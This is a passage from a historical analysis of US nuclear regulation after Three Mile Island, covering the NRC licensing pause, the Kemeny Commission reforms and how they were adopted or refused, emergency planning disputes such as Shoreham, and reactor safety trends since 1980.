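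The pause in new licenses began in the spring of 1979, when the NRC moved many of its reviewers from license applications to work on the accident. No single order started it. The NRC needed no new powers to delay licenses, because the law set no deadline for approving a plant.

Some NRC staff wanted to resume licensing before the inquiries reported. At an NRC meeting in 1979, one official described considering whether to wait for the Kemeny Commission and the agency's own special inquiry, then deciding to move ahead. The staff had already identified changes that operating reactors needed. The official wanted to start making those changes promptly and to require them of plants that hoped for licenses soon.

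In October 1979 the NRC's commissioners announced that the agency would issue no new permit or operating license without their approval. In November they suspended the "immediate effectiveness" rule, under which a license could take effect as soon as a licensing board ruled for the applicant. The commissioners had left most licensing cases to an appeal board before the accident, but now they had to decide each one themselves.

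On December 7 Carter endorsed the pause but urged the NRC to end it within six months. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was soon considering a way to do so. The NRC's *ACRS 1979 Letter Reports*, a list of the committee's correspondence, shows that on December 11 the committee wrote about both the pause and running Sequoyah 1, a finished reactor in Tennessee, at low power for an interim period.

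A low-power license let the owner load fuel and run tests at up to 5 percent of full power. The Davis-Besse reactor had also been running at low power during its incident, which was some evidence that operating at low power would limit the danger. Sequoyah 1 received the first low-power license in February 1980, eleven months after the accident. North Anna 2 in Virginia received the first full-power license that August.

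| Reactor | Low-power license | Full-power license |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 1, Tennessee | February 1980 | September 1980 |
| North Anna 2, Virginia | April 1980 | August 1980 |
| Salem 2, New Jersey | April 1980 | May 1981 |
| Farley 2, Alabama | October 1980 | March 1981 |

The pause therefore lasted about eleven months for low-power operation and almost seventeen for full power, well past Carter's deadline. The NRC granted the first three low-power licenses before it had settled what it would require of new plants. It issued the TMI Action Plan, its list of changes required of itself and of reactor owners, in May 1980, and in June the commissioners specified which items a new operating license would have to satisfy. Congress wanted to monitor the process, so the NRC began sending it monthly reports on licensing. The first report covered the seven months from April 17 to November 15,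 1980.

### The moratoria that failed

The proposals in Congress were narrower than what the NRC was already doing. In May 1979 Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts was sponsoring a six-month moratorium on construction permits. He said it would hold up six reactors, according to a newspaper report that month, *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. They were Pebble Springs 1 and 2 in Oregon, Palo Verde 4 and 5 in Arizona, Pilgrim 2 in Massachusetts and Allens Creek 1 in Texas. A spokesman for Boston Edison, the main owner of Pilgrim 2, called the idea "silly" and said six months would do nothing for safety. A separate proposal to stop new reactors from operating could have affected seven plants that year.

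The Senate voted first, on July 17, rejecting by 34 to 57 an amendment from Gary Hart and Edward Kennedy that would have stopped new construction permits for six months from January 1980. According to *Nuclear Power* (1979), an entry in the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard of congressional votes, the delay would have given the Kemeny Commission time to investigate and the administration time to act on its findings.

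Markey's amendment reached the House floor on November 29, a month after the Kemeny Commission reported, and lost 135 to 254. Markey argued that the NRC should issue no new construction permits until the government had carried out all of the commission's reforms. However, his amendment set a term of only six months, which could easily have passed before the government finished the reforms, or even started some of them. LCV's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) calls the vote the year's most important nuclear vote for environmentalists, but concedes that the amendment was partly symbolic, because the NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits. At most it would have affected six to eight plants.

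The Kemeny report does not seem to have changed many minds in Congress. About 37 percent of senators voting in July supported a moratorium, as did 35 percent of representatives voting in November, though the two chambers are only roughly comparable. At least one influential member, House Interior Committee chairman Morris Udall, did change his mind. He had opposed a moratorium as recently as the summer, but in The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings*, he warned that without one there would be "a tendency to use Band-Aids where surgery is required." The same article cites an Associated Press and NBC News poll in which most Americans favored halting construction until public safety could be assured.

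Udall and Hart were criticizing the Kemeny Commission, which had come close to recommending a halt. Kemeny (1979) writes in *Supplemental View by John G. Kemeny* that the members considered three versions, all limited to construction permits. Eight of the twelve members voted for at least one version, but none got the seven votes it needed.

Kemeny gives the wording of the version of the moratorium that came closest to passing, with six votes in favor, four against and two abstentions. It would have stopped new construction permits until the commission, the NRC's own inquiry and the congressional investigations had all reported, and until the president and Congress had had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the recommendations. This condition was weak because the president and Congress could have met it by reading the reports and rejecting everything in them. Kemeny voted for this version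 and for a stronger one that got only four votes, and wrote that he very much regretted the result. His statement does not give the terms of the stronger version or of the third.

The commission instead recommended conditions on each license. Before issuing any new construction permit or operating license, the NRC was to assess whether the plant needed the new safety improvements, review whether the utility was competent to run it and trained its operators properly, and approve the state and local emergency plans. The recommendation set no waiting period but was otherwise tougher than the halt that failed. It applied to operating licenses, and so to the dozens of plants under construction, while the halt would have affected only a few that no one had started to build.

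The NRC's own pause covered both construction permits and operating licenses, and for construction permits it never really ended. In March 1981 the agency still had not issued a final rule setting the requirements for pending applications. Utilities canceled all six reactors on Markey's list as a decades-long period without new orders began.

### Plants that were already running

On March 29, 1979, the day after the accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, petitioned the NRC to suspend the license of every pressurized water reactor, the type used at Three Mile Island and at most other American plants. The NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979) reprints the petition. Under the NRC's rules, the emergency cooling had to keep the fuel from melting even if the largest pipe in the system broke. The accident at TMI-2 began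 with a milder failure than that, but the group asserted that some fuel had melted anyway and concluded that the safety analyses for all these reactors were invalid.

The petition was right about the melting, years before anyone could look inside the reactor, but its conclusion does not quite follow. The analyses had wrongly assumed that a crew would leave the emergency cooling on. That was a good reason to change the training and instructions at every similar plant quickly, but a much weaker reason to shut them all. The NRC took almost eight months to acknowledge the petition formally, then promised a decision "within a reasonable time," and never ordered the general shutdown.

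The NRC did act against the reactors most like TMI-2, the seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors licensed to operate at five other sites. In late April and May 1979 their owners agreed to shut them down or keep them shut. The NRC confirmed this with orders that listed what each owner had to do before restarting, such as making the backup feedwater more reliable and retraining the operators. By mid-July it had cleared all seven to run again. It told the owners of reactors from other manufacturers to check their equipment and procedures but did not require them to shut down.

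TMI-1 had the same basic design as those seven reactors but stayed shut for more than six years. On June 22, 1979, Governor Thornburgh wrote to the NRC to oppose any restart until it had resolved "a number of very serious issues." Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by a local group critical of the plant, records that the NRC ordered an indefinite shutdown on July 2. On August 9 the agency set up a licensing board to hold hearings on whether the reactor could run safely.

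Much of the TMI-1 case concerned whether the company was fit to run a reactor. The plant's design alone cannot explain the long shutdown, since the NRC had accepted modest changes at the other Babcock and Wilcox plants. The licensing board began to rule in the company's favor in 1981 but had to reopen the hearings after the NRC learned that some operators had cheated on their licensing exams. There was also evidence that staff at TMI-2 had falsified records of coolant leaks before the accident, and in 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over its leak tests and no contest to six more.

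A group of local residents argued in court that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm that a restart would cause them. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal environmental law did not require this. The ruling removed what may have been the residents' best argument, since their mental stress was well established.

The commissioners voted four to one in May 1985 to let TMI-1 restart. The Supreme Court declined to block the restart, and the reactor started up that October. In March 1981 Senator Steve Symms of Idaho had said the idle reactor was costing Pennsylvania's electricity customers $12 million a month. At that rate, the 75 months from the NRC's July 1979 order to the restart would have cost them about $900 million. Part of that cost would have arisen without the NRC's order, because in late 1981 the company discovered widespread corrosion in the steam generator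 tubes, and the repairs would have kept the reactor shut for a long time.

### The 1981 dispute over finished plants

Construction had continued through the pause at most of the plants being built in 1979, and by early 1981 some were nearing completion faster than the NRC could review them. At a March hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing Delays* (1981), Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming reported an NRC forecast that 12 of the 13 plants utilities expected to finish in 1981 and 1982 would have to wait for a license. The NRC expected these delays to total about 90 months, an average of seven and a half months each.

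William Lee, the president of Duke Power, testified for the industry that delay cost $30 to $40 million per plant per month. At that rate, 90 plant-months of delay would cost $2.7 to $3.6 billion. His estimate rose to $7 to $10 billion when he included the plants due in 1983. He also cited a Department of Energy estimate that the 1981 and 1982 delays would make utilities burn an extra 42 million barrels of oil.

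Lee's monthly figure combined the price of replacement electricity with interest on the money already spent. This probably exaggerates the cost to the country, since the utility owed the interest whether the plant ran or not. The 90-month figure is also uncertain, because it depended on when utilities would finish building. Symms worried that the NRC predicted shorter delays because it assumed later completion dates than the utilities did, not because it expected quicker licensing. His criticism of the NRC also weakens the industry's estimate, because a plant delayed by construction is not waiting for a license.

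Diablo Canyon 1, a reactor in California, seemed finished when the NRC gave it a low-power license in September 1981, after its owner had waited for years. Within days an engineer found that the company had used the wrong diagrams to design some of the reactor's earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the license in November, and the reactor did not get its full-power license until 1984.

The two sides also disagreed about the causes. Lee accepted that the accident had burdened the NRC, but he blamed poor priorities, inefficient public hearings and the suspension of the immediate effectiveness rule. He said that fewer than 200 of the NRC's 3,200 employees worked directly on reactor licensing. If he was right, about 6 percent of the staff did this work, less than eighteen months after the Kemeny Commission had accused the agency of being preoccupied with licensing.

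The NRC also listed lengthy hearings among the causes of the delay, but added the new reviews required after the accident, a partial hiring freeze and the work on the TMI-1 case. Experienced reviewers had moved to the inspection office and to a new office that studied data from running plants. The Kemeny Commission had criticized the NRC for neglecting this kind of work, so part of the delay came from correcting that fault. The NRC also noted that hearings had not delayed any of the four plants completed in fiscal 1980. Three had faced no formal opposition, and North Anna 2 had finished its hearing earlier.

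The NRC asked Congress for temporary authority to let finished plants run at up to 5 percent of full power before their hearings ended. Lee wanted that authority to extend to full power, arguing that a plant could go from low to full power in a few weeks while hearings might take many months. The first four plants licensed after the accident had taken between four and thirteen months to move from a low-power license to a full-power one. Lee also thought it "shameful" to argue about whether a plant should have been built after its owner had spent a billion dollars on it. He proposed a single license to build and operate, with the public hearing held before construction. This would have removed the pressure on officials to approve a finished plant, but required them to settle more of the design at the start.

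Operating plants also had a licensing problem. In November 1980, a federal appeals court ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the agency could not change a license before holding any requested hearing, even if the change posed no significant hazard. The NRC told Congress that about 750 such changes were pending and that some reactors might have to cut their power or shut down while they waited. Congress overturned the ruling in January 1983 in a law that also gave the NRC temporary authority to license plants before their hearings were complete.

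### What the pause achieved

The Kemeny Commission's approach of attaching conditions to each license could have put much of the same pressure on owners as the pause, because a utility losing tens of millions of dollars a month will agree to most changes to open its plant. But the NRC had no agreed list of conditions until May 1980, fourteen months after the accident. The pause's main benefit was giving the NRC that time to decide what to require. It also let owners make changes before their reactors had run and become radioactive, which is easier than backfitting them afterward.

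The pause improved public safety only slightly while it lasted. Only four finished reactors were waiting for licenses in fiscal 1980, while about 70 others were already running. If each reactor was equally likely to have an accident, keeping all four shut reduced the national risk by about 5 percent. The NRC could reduce it much more by correcting training and procedures at the running plants, so the official who wanted to order those changes without waiting for the inquiries had the better argument about where to start.

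The NRC itself also decided when the pause should end, although two inquiries had found its judgment seriously deficient. Kemeny had seen this risk in a moratorium. The NRC waited for the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries to finish before licensing Sequoyah 1, but it issued the license about three months before its own Action Plan. This was fairly safe because the license limited the plant to 5 percent power. Conditions on each license would not have solved the problem of trust either, because the same commissioners would have decided whether each plant had met them.

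## Which reforms were adopted and which were refused

By President Carter's count, the Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first replied to them in November 1979, within weeks of the report. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), the NRC's ten-year review, went through them again one at a time. By then the NRC had accepted most of what the Kemeny Commission wanted for operators, control rooms and emergency plans. Proposals that would have taken power from the five NRC commissioners were much less likely to be adopted. The review is a good record of dates and actions, but the NRC was assessing its own work, and in at least one case it claimed to agree with a recommendation that it had not really followed.

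| Recommendation | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the five commissioners with one administrator | Carter kept the five and strengthened the chairman | 1980 |
| Create a permanent oversight committee | Carter created one, but it lasted only until 1981 | 1980 |
| Study operating experience systematically | The NRC set up a separate office | 1979 |
| Review control rooms | The NRC required a review at every plant | Guidelines in 1981 |
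| Have the NRC accredit operator training | The NRC left accreditation to the industry and monitored it | 1985 |
| Require approved emergency plans for new licenses | The NRC did so, and included running plants | 1980 |
| Favor safety unless costs clearly outweigh it | The NRC adopted a cost test for most new requirements at existing plants | 1985, revised 1988 |
| Settle safety issues earlier in licensing | The NRC created a combined license | 1989 |
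| Put new plants in remote areas | The NRC left its siting rules alone | No change by 1989 |

### One administrator or five commissioners

The Kemeny Commission wanted Congress to replace the five-member body that headed the NRC with a single administrator. The president would choose someone from outside the agency, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss that person at any time. The commission's final report, *The Need for Change* (1979), argued that nobody was really managing the NRC. The commissioners were unsure of their own role, the offices below them communicated badly, and a group of five seemed a poor choice to manage an emergency. Earlier studies had repeatedly criticized the agency with little effect, so the Kemeny Commission wanted a new head with the freedom to reorganize the staff and bring in new people.

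In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (1979), delivered on December 7, Carter said he agreed fully with "the letter and the spirit and the intent" of the recommendations, but he refused the biggest one, which was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. He would instead keep the five commissioners, give the chairman more power, and appoint a new chairman from outside the NRC. Four of the five commissioners had already said they would not support a single administrator.

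Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which appears in the U.S. Code (1980) with Carter's explanations, became law when Congress did not disapprove it. The commissioners kept joint control over policy, rules and licensing cases. The chairman became the principal executive officer, directed most of the staff, and could act alone for the NRC in an emergency. Under the old law, the commissioners could not hand their emergency powers to one member. Carter thought group deliberation helped with policy and individual cases but not with day-to-day management. In its testimony on the plan, *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the GAO called the NRC's first five years complacent and also favored a stronger chairman if the commission was kept.

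Most of the commissioners opposed even this compromise, concluding that it had the worst features of both a commission and a single administrator. John Ahearne, whom Carter had made chairman, presented their objections to Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne* (1980), although he disagreed with them and would have preferred a single administrator. His colleagues feared that a chairman in the minority could use control of the staff to frustrate the majority, by shaping policy papers before the others saw them or by withholding information. They also feared that a chairman who ran the staff might quietly carry out the president's wishes, because the president could remove him as chairman. A single administrator would at least be openly responsible to the president.

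Carter made some concessions in May. As he explained in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980), the commissioners would have a say in filling four more senior posts, and the chairman would have to keep them fully informed. But they did not get what they most wanted, the right of a majority to take up any agency business it chose.

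The plan was a reasonable response to the confusion of March 1979, when the NRC needed one person to decide whether to recommend an evacuation, but it did less to provide the new leadership the Kemeny Commission wanted. Carter never installed an outsider as chairman, and Ahearne, who had been a commissioner during the accident, still held the post when Carter's term ended. In 1981 President Reagan briefly restored Joseph Hendrie, the chairman who had worried about the hydrogen bubble, before appointing Nunzio Palladino, an engineering dean at Pennsylvania State University.

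The Senate passed a bill in 1988 to put the NRC under a single administrator, but the House did not act on it. By 1989 three of the five commissioners supported the change, with some qualifications. Even the recommendation to bring the agency's leaders and main offices together took years to carry out. The government bought a building in Rockville, Maryland, in late 1986, but in 1989 the NRC was still waiting for a second one to hold the rest of the headquarters staff.

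### Who would watch the NRC

The Kemeny Commission wanted a permanent committee of up to 15 people, including at least one governor and members of the general public, to examine the NRC and the industry and report at least once a year. In March 1980 Carter created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee by executive order and appointed Governor Bruce Babbitt, who had served on the commission, to lead it. His budget office also drafted a bill to give the committee a basis in law.

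In a letter of May 1, 1980, the NRC commissioners did not object to the bill as a whole, but they thought the word "oversight" might cast doubt on their independence and wanted an assurance that the committee would not try to influence pending cases. Two of them, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, argued that a committee established by law would undermine the NRC's authority. The committee issued a report on reactor licensing in July 1981 and then ceased to exist, about 16 months after Carter created it.

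In 1984 Congress told the NRC to study whether an independent organization should investigate serious events at plants. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study and found the NRC's existing investigations technically competent, but still recommended an office of nuclear safety, established by law and reporting directly to the commissioners. The NRC adopted many of Brookhaven's smaller suggestions but rejected the new office, arguing that its own office for studying operating data already provided enough independence. That office was separate from the licensing staff, but both answered to the same executive director.

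The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also gained little. The Kemeny Commission wanted it to have a larger staff, and in January 1980 the committee asked for ten more senior people. By 1989 its staff was smaller than in the early 1980s, which the NRC attributed to declining resources. The committee did gain the right to a written answer within 90 days when it recommended a new rule. The Kemeny Commission had also proposed letting it argue in licensing hearings as a party. Both the NRC and the committee opposed this because they feared it would turn independent advisers into litigants.

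### How the TMI Action Plan worked

The NRC combined the recommendations from the inquiries in the TMI Action Plan. Later in 1980 it issued a second document that spelled out the approved requirements and the deadlines for meeting them. It wrote to the owners of plants that already had licenses, asking them to commit to dates, and confirmed many of the commitments with formal orders.

Some deadlines came quickly. *Task I.A.2*, the NRC's record of the items on operator training, shows that from May 1, 1980, a company's top management had to certify that each applicant for an operator's license was competent and fit. From August 1, applicants had to spend three months in the control room as an extra person on the shift. From December 1, applicants for a senior operator's license had to have held an ordinary one for a year.

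For less urgent items, the NRC estimated how much radiation exposure each would prevent and divided that by the cost. It measured exposure in person-rem, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. One item would have required crews to rehearse emergencies at the plant during their shifts. The NRC assumed that a core would melt once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, that operator error would cause half of these accidents, and that drills would improve operators' performance by 2 percent. On those assumptions, drills would prevent one meltdown in every 2 million years of reactor operation.

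The NRC also assumed an average exposure of 2.4 million person-rem per meltdown, and 143 plants with 28 years left to run. The drills would therefore prevent about 4,800 person-rem of exposure, or between one and two deaths at the rate implied by the Kemeny Commission's cancer projection. At a cost of $76.9 million, they would prevent about 62 person-rem per million dollars, and the NRC gave them a low priority.

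The accident at TMI-2 does not fit these assumptions well. Even if all 72 reactors operating in 1979 had been running for 20 years, they would have accumulated 1,440 reactor-years, and the assumed rate would have given only about a 7 percent chance of a meltdown. But the actual meltdown exposed the public to about 2,000 person-rem, a tiny fraction of the assumed average. One accident is not enough to settle either the meltdown rate or the average exposure. The result also depended on the guess that drills would improve performance by 2 percent. If the true figure were 10 percent, drills would have scored over 300.

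The NRC gave high priority to a proposal that plant owners review the training of all their operations staff. It estimated that this would reduce public exposure by 122,400 person-rem at a cost of $691 million, or about 177 person-rem per million dollars, and would also reduce workers' exposure. But the same analysis lists a reduction of 9 person-rem per reactor-year, which is about 36,000 person-rem over the plants' remaining 4,000 reactor-years. With that total, the proposal would have scored lower on public exposure than drills did.

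The NRC closed the items on drills and training review in 1985 without imposing new requirements. For the drills, it published a study for information only. For the training review, it relied on an accreditation program run by INPO, the industry's inspection body, although the Kemeny Commission had wanted the government to accredit the training. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC's policy statement did not satisfy a 1982 law on training, and the agency adopted a binding rule in 1993.

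### Operators, control rooms and multiple failures

Even without those two items, the changes to operator licensing were substantial. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the reforms up to 1985, notes that candidates had needed only 70 percent to pass the NRC's exam. The NRC raised the overall pass mark to 80 percent. It also required more instruction in heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, which might have helped the crew at TMI-2 recognize that the water around the core was boiling. Operators also had to learn how to use a plant's equipment in an accident that had badly damaged the core.

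Every applicant for an operator's license now had to take a test on a simulator, in addition to a written exam and an oral test in the plant. Plant owners had to train operators on simulators to diagnose malfunctions and recover from them. The NRC also began examining operators who already held licenses.

The NRC published guidelines for control rooms in 1981 and required each plant owner to conduct a detailed review. The owner listed the tasks operators would have to perform in an emergency, worked out what information and controls each task required, and compared these with what was on the panels. It then sent the NRC a schedule of changes and justified leaving any significant problem uncorrected. Plants also installed a display that gathered the most important safety readings in one place. The improvements were still under way in 1989. Carter had also wanted control rooms to be standardized,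 but separate reviews of existing rooms could do little to achieve that.

Owners also made changes that directly addressed the accident. They gave operators a more reliable way to tell whether the relief valves were open, and connected the valves to backup power. They set reactors to shut down as soon as the main feedwater flow dropped, without waiting for pressure to rise, so that the relief valves would open less often.

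The NRC was slower to change the way it classified equipment. The Kemeny Commission disliked the sharp line between safety-related equipment and everything else, and wanted priorities based on how much each part mattered. The NRC kept the line but paid more attention to equipment not classed as safety-related. It did not adopt a rule allowing graded categories until 2004, and owners could choose whether to use it.

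Single-failure analysis also survived as a design rule. The NRC supplemented it with probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the 1975 Rasmussen study. The agency set up a branch to apply the method, and by 1989 it was asking for an examination of every operating plant. This was better than requiring applicants to analyze two failures instead of one, because the method could include operators' mistakes. But the estimates were rough: Walker and Wellock report that, according to an NRC tabulation, the true risk of a melted core could be ten times higher or lower than estimated. In 1997 the commissioners required a water spray system in the containment building of a new Westinghouse design, although the risk assessment indicated that the design was safe enough without it.

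The NRC created the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979 to catch warnings like those from Davis-Besse. Its staff looked for patterns in reports from operating plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the engineer whose analysis of small leaks the NRC had failed to pass on before the accident. The NRC also placed resident inspectors at every site, so it depended less on visits and company records.

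### Emergency plans and the Shoreham plant

The Kemeny Commission found almost no detailed emergency plans in the communities around Three Mile Island, and recommended that the NRC approve state and local plans before issuing any new license. Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead in planning outside the plants. In August 1980 the NRC adopted a rule that went further by also covering plants already running. Each owner needed a plan to protect people within 10 miles, by evacuation if necessary. The NRC and FEMA would evaluate the plan and test it in exercises.

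At Three Mile Island, the zone for protecting residents had previously extended 2 miles, so the new one was 25 times larger in area. The Kemeny Commission had wanted more flexible plans, with different responses at different distances for a range of possible accidents. It also wanted potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, to be available to the public. By 1989 plants kept such drugs for their own emergency workers, but the NRC did not require supplies for nearby residents.

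The new rule's weakness was that the NRC could not order a state or county to take part. A plan generally needed the local police and fire departments, so a government that opposed a plant could put the plant's license in doubt by refusing to cooperate, without having to prove that anything was wrong with the reactor. According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC understood this when it wrote the rule but had little choice but to assume that governments would cooperate.

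The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, received its construction permit in 1973. Ten years later, with the reactor nearly finished, Suffolk County decided that no emergency plan could protect its residents and refused to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo also refused to cooperate, arguing that people could not evacuate Long Island if the plant had a major accident. The plant's supporters replied that the emergency planning rule did not call for evacuating the whole island.

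They were right about the rule, but people outside the zone might have left anyway. At Three Mile Island, many more people left than the governor had advised to go. A similar response on Long Island could have blocked the roads that people near the plant needed. On the other hand, Long Island was just as narrow in 1973, and the owner had built nearly the whole plant before the objection to its location became decisive.

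The NRC let Shoreham run at low power for tests in 1985. In 1989 its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, agreed to give up the plant in return for concessions from the state, including higher electricity rates. The NRC granted a full-power license that April, but Shoreham never operated commercially.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had a similar problem, because its 10-mile zone extended into Massachusetts. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis refused to help with the planning, arguing that crowds on nearby beaches could not evacuate in time. By 1988 the NRC had adopted a "realism rule," under which it assumed that governments would do their best to protect people in a real emergency even if they had refused to plan for one. The agency could then approve a plan that the utility had written alone, and Seabrook received its license in 1990.

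The NRC required emergency plans because officials at Three Mile Island had tried to help without adequate preparation. The realism rule assumed that officials who refused to plan would still respond to an accident. This was plausible, since no governor would ignore a meltdown, but the rule largely removed the local veto by again accepting some of the risk of an unprepared response. The veto had seldom mattered in practice. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC issued full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors, many with little opposition.

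### The backfit rule and the combined license

After the accident, the NRC imposed so many changes on existing plants that owners wanted limits. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new backfit rule. Before imposing most new requirements on an existing plant, the agency now had to show that the change would substantially increase public safety and that the benefit justified the cost.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC's safety standards, challenged the rule in court. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck it down because it could have let the agency consider cost when deciding what the law required for "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC revised the rule in 1988 so that plants must provide adequate protection whatever it costs, and the cost test applies only to improvements beyond that.

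In its ten-year review, the NRC cited the backfit rule as its response to the Kemeny Commission's recommendation on cost, and said it was in "complete accord" with a presumption in favor of safety. But the rule's test is quite different from the Commission's. Suppose a change would cost $10 million and bring benefits worth between $5 million and $14 million. The Commission's test would favor the change, because the costs do not clearly outweigh the benefits. Under the backfit rule, the NRC would have trouble showing that the benefits justified the cost.

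The estimates for the Action Plan suggest how strict a cost test can be. The NRC commonly valued a person-rem at $1,000 in those years. The drills would have cost about $16,000 for each person-rem saved, and the training review about $5,600, even with the more favorable estimate. These figures cover only the public's exposure to radiation and leave out the cost of a ruined reactor, by far the largest measurable loss at TMI-2. Still, some test was reasonable. The Kemeny Commission itself had warned that too many rules could work against safety, and owners have a limited number of engineers to carry out changes.

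The combined license addressed the complaint that the NRC did its full safety review after the owner had spent most of the money. In April 1989 the agency adopted rules that let a company apply for one license to build and operate a reactor, much as William Lee of Duke Power had proposed in 1981. The NRC could approve a standard design in advance and could separately approve a site, after reviewing whether emergency planning was feasible there. Once the plant was built, the NRC mainly had to decide whether it met the criteria in the license. Under these rules, a dispute like the one over Shoreham should come up before construction.

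Applicants now had to submit an "essentially complete design" at the start, and the commissioners, their staff and the manufacturers disagreed for years about what that meant. They settled on asking for more detail about the parts that mattered most to safety. A drawback of early approval is that the public has less opportunity to reopen an issue after construction.

By 1989 no company had applied to build a new reactor for more than a decade, so the NRC could not test the new process right away. It issued the first combined licenses in February 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, almost 33 years after the accident.

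### The warning about unchanged organizations

The Kemeny Commission had warned that technical repairs would not solve the basic problem if unchanged organizations carried them out in a "business as usual" atmosphere. Its plan depended heavily on changing who ran the NRC, but Carter and Congress did not adopt that part.

The warning was too pessimistic about the specific repairs. The old five-member NRC toughened the operators' exams, required reviews of control rooms, put inspectors at every plant, and set up an office to study the plants' operating experience. It also seems to have become less eager to please the industry. In 1994 a consulting firm's report for an industry group called the agency's approach "negative and punitive." Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, but this criticism is very different from that of 1979, when one of the NRC's own commissioners described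 it as trying to nurture the industry.

The warning is better supported on independence. The NRC judged its own progress and rejected Brookhaven's proposal for a stronger internal investigator, and the committee meant to oversee the agency did not last. It is also hard to separate changes in the NRC's attitudes from changes in its workload. Utilities stopped applying for construction permits after 1978, and the NRC had finished most of the remaining operating licenses by the late 1980s. With few plants left to license, it would have turned its attention to operating plants anyway. In 1999 the NRC closed the separate office for operating experience and divided its work among other parts of the agency.

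## Whether reactors became safer afterward

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weak evidence that reactors became safer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the accident. At the rate the NRC assumed for the TMI Action Plan, one meltdown in every 20,000 reactor-years, they had about an 80 percent chance of avoiding a meltdown even if the reforms had no effect. If the reforms made a meltdown five times less likely, the chance was about 96 percent. Researchers therefore have to count milder events, which happen more often, and hope that these are related to the severe ones.

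### Trends since 1980

The most common measure of reactor safety is the frequency of scrams, emergency shutdowns in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. A scram means a safety system has worked, but it usually also means something else has failed, and it puts sudden stress on hot, pressurized equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) collects forty years of figures on scrams and other measures. The institute lobbies for the industry and wrote the report to demonstrate improvement, but it took most of its numbers from the NRC and INPO, the industry's inspection body.

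| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams in a year, median reactor | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Scrams in a year, all reactors | 285 (1988) | Under 50 (2019) |
| Share of possible output available, median reactor | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) |
| Workers' collective dose per reactor, in person-rem | 791 (1980) | 60 (2023) |

Reactors also ran for much more of the year in 2000 than in 1980, so scrams per hour of operation fell faster than the table shows. The decline continued in the NRC's own count. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows automatic scrams per reactor falling from 0.64 in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008. INPO counted no significant operating events in 2018.

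The NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980* and a later edition of the same series show a thirteenfold drop in workers' radiation doses. Starting from 1980 makes the improvement look larger, because crews were then installing changes ordered after the accident, and some of that work exposed them to radiation.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate core-damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's core would overheat badly enough to damage the fuel. The industry's average estimate fell about tenfold from the early 1990s, but analysts had also changed their models. To exclude the effect of those changes, the Nuclear Energy Institute ran the NRC's current models for six types of reactor twice, once with older data on equipment failures and other malfunctions and once with recent data. The estimated frequency fell by a factor of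 2.7 to 6.8, with an average of 4.3. For a Babcock and Wilcox reactor like TMI-2, it fell from about once in 13,400 years to once in 47,000.

The smaller figure is the better estimate because it removes the effect of changes to the models. It may be too low, since the calculation left out improvements to hardware and procedures. However, the period it covers begins more than a decade after the accident, and a model includes only the kinds of failure its builders thought of.

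The NRC also looks for "precursors," events or faults that raised the chance of core damage by roughly one in a million or more. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both failures of the outside power supply, account for about 65 percent of the total added risk. Emergency diesel generator failures have become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, which ties the record set in 1990–1992. One of the ten precursors in 2024 was a pressurizer relief valve at South Texas 1 that had been out of order for a year.

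The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. That year the NRC also rated its own completion of routine inspections red, its worst rating, which it attributed to the government shutdown.

### The same plants before and after

Industry averages can improve because new plants join or bad ones leave. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) avoided much of this problem by following 47 plants that were all running before 1976. The study used 5,349 "operating spells," the periods between one shutdown and the next, from 1976 to 1991 to estimate how likely a running plant was to have an unplanned outage, usually a scram after a malfunction.

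This risk is high just after a plant restarts, falls, and then rises again in a long run. The study used a Cox proportional hazards model, which lets the risk follow any pattern over time and estimates how far each plant's risk is above or below that pattern in each period. The model also adjusted for the time since refueling, the length of the previous shutdown, and whether the plant was in its first year. When a run ended in a planned shutdown, the model counted the plant as free of an unplanned outage up to that point.

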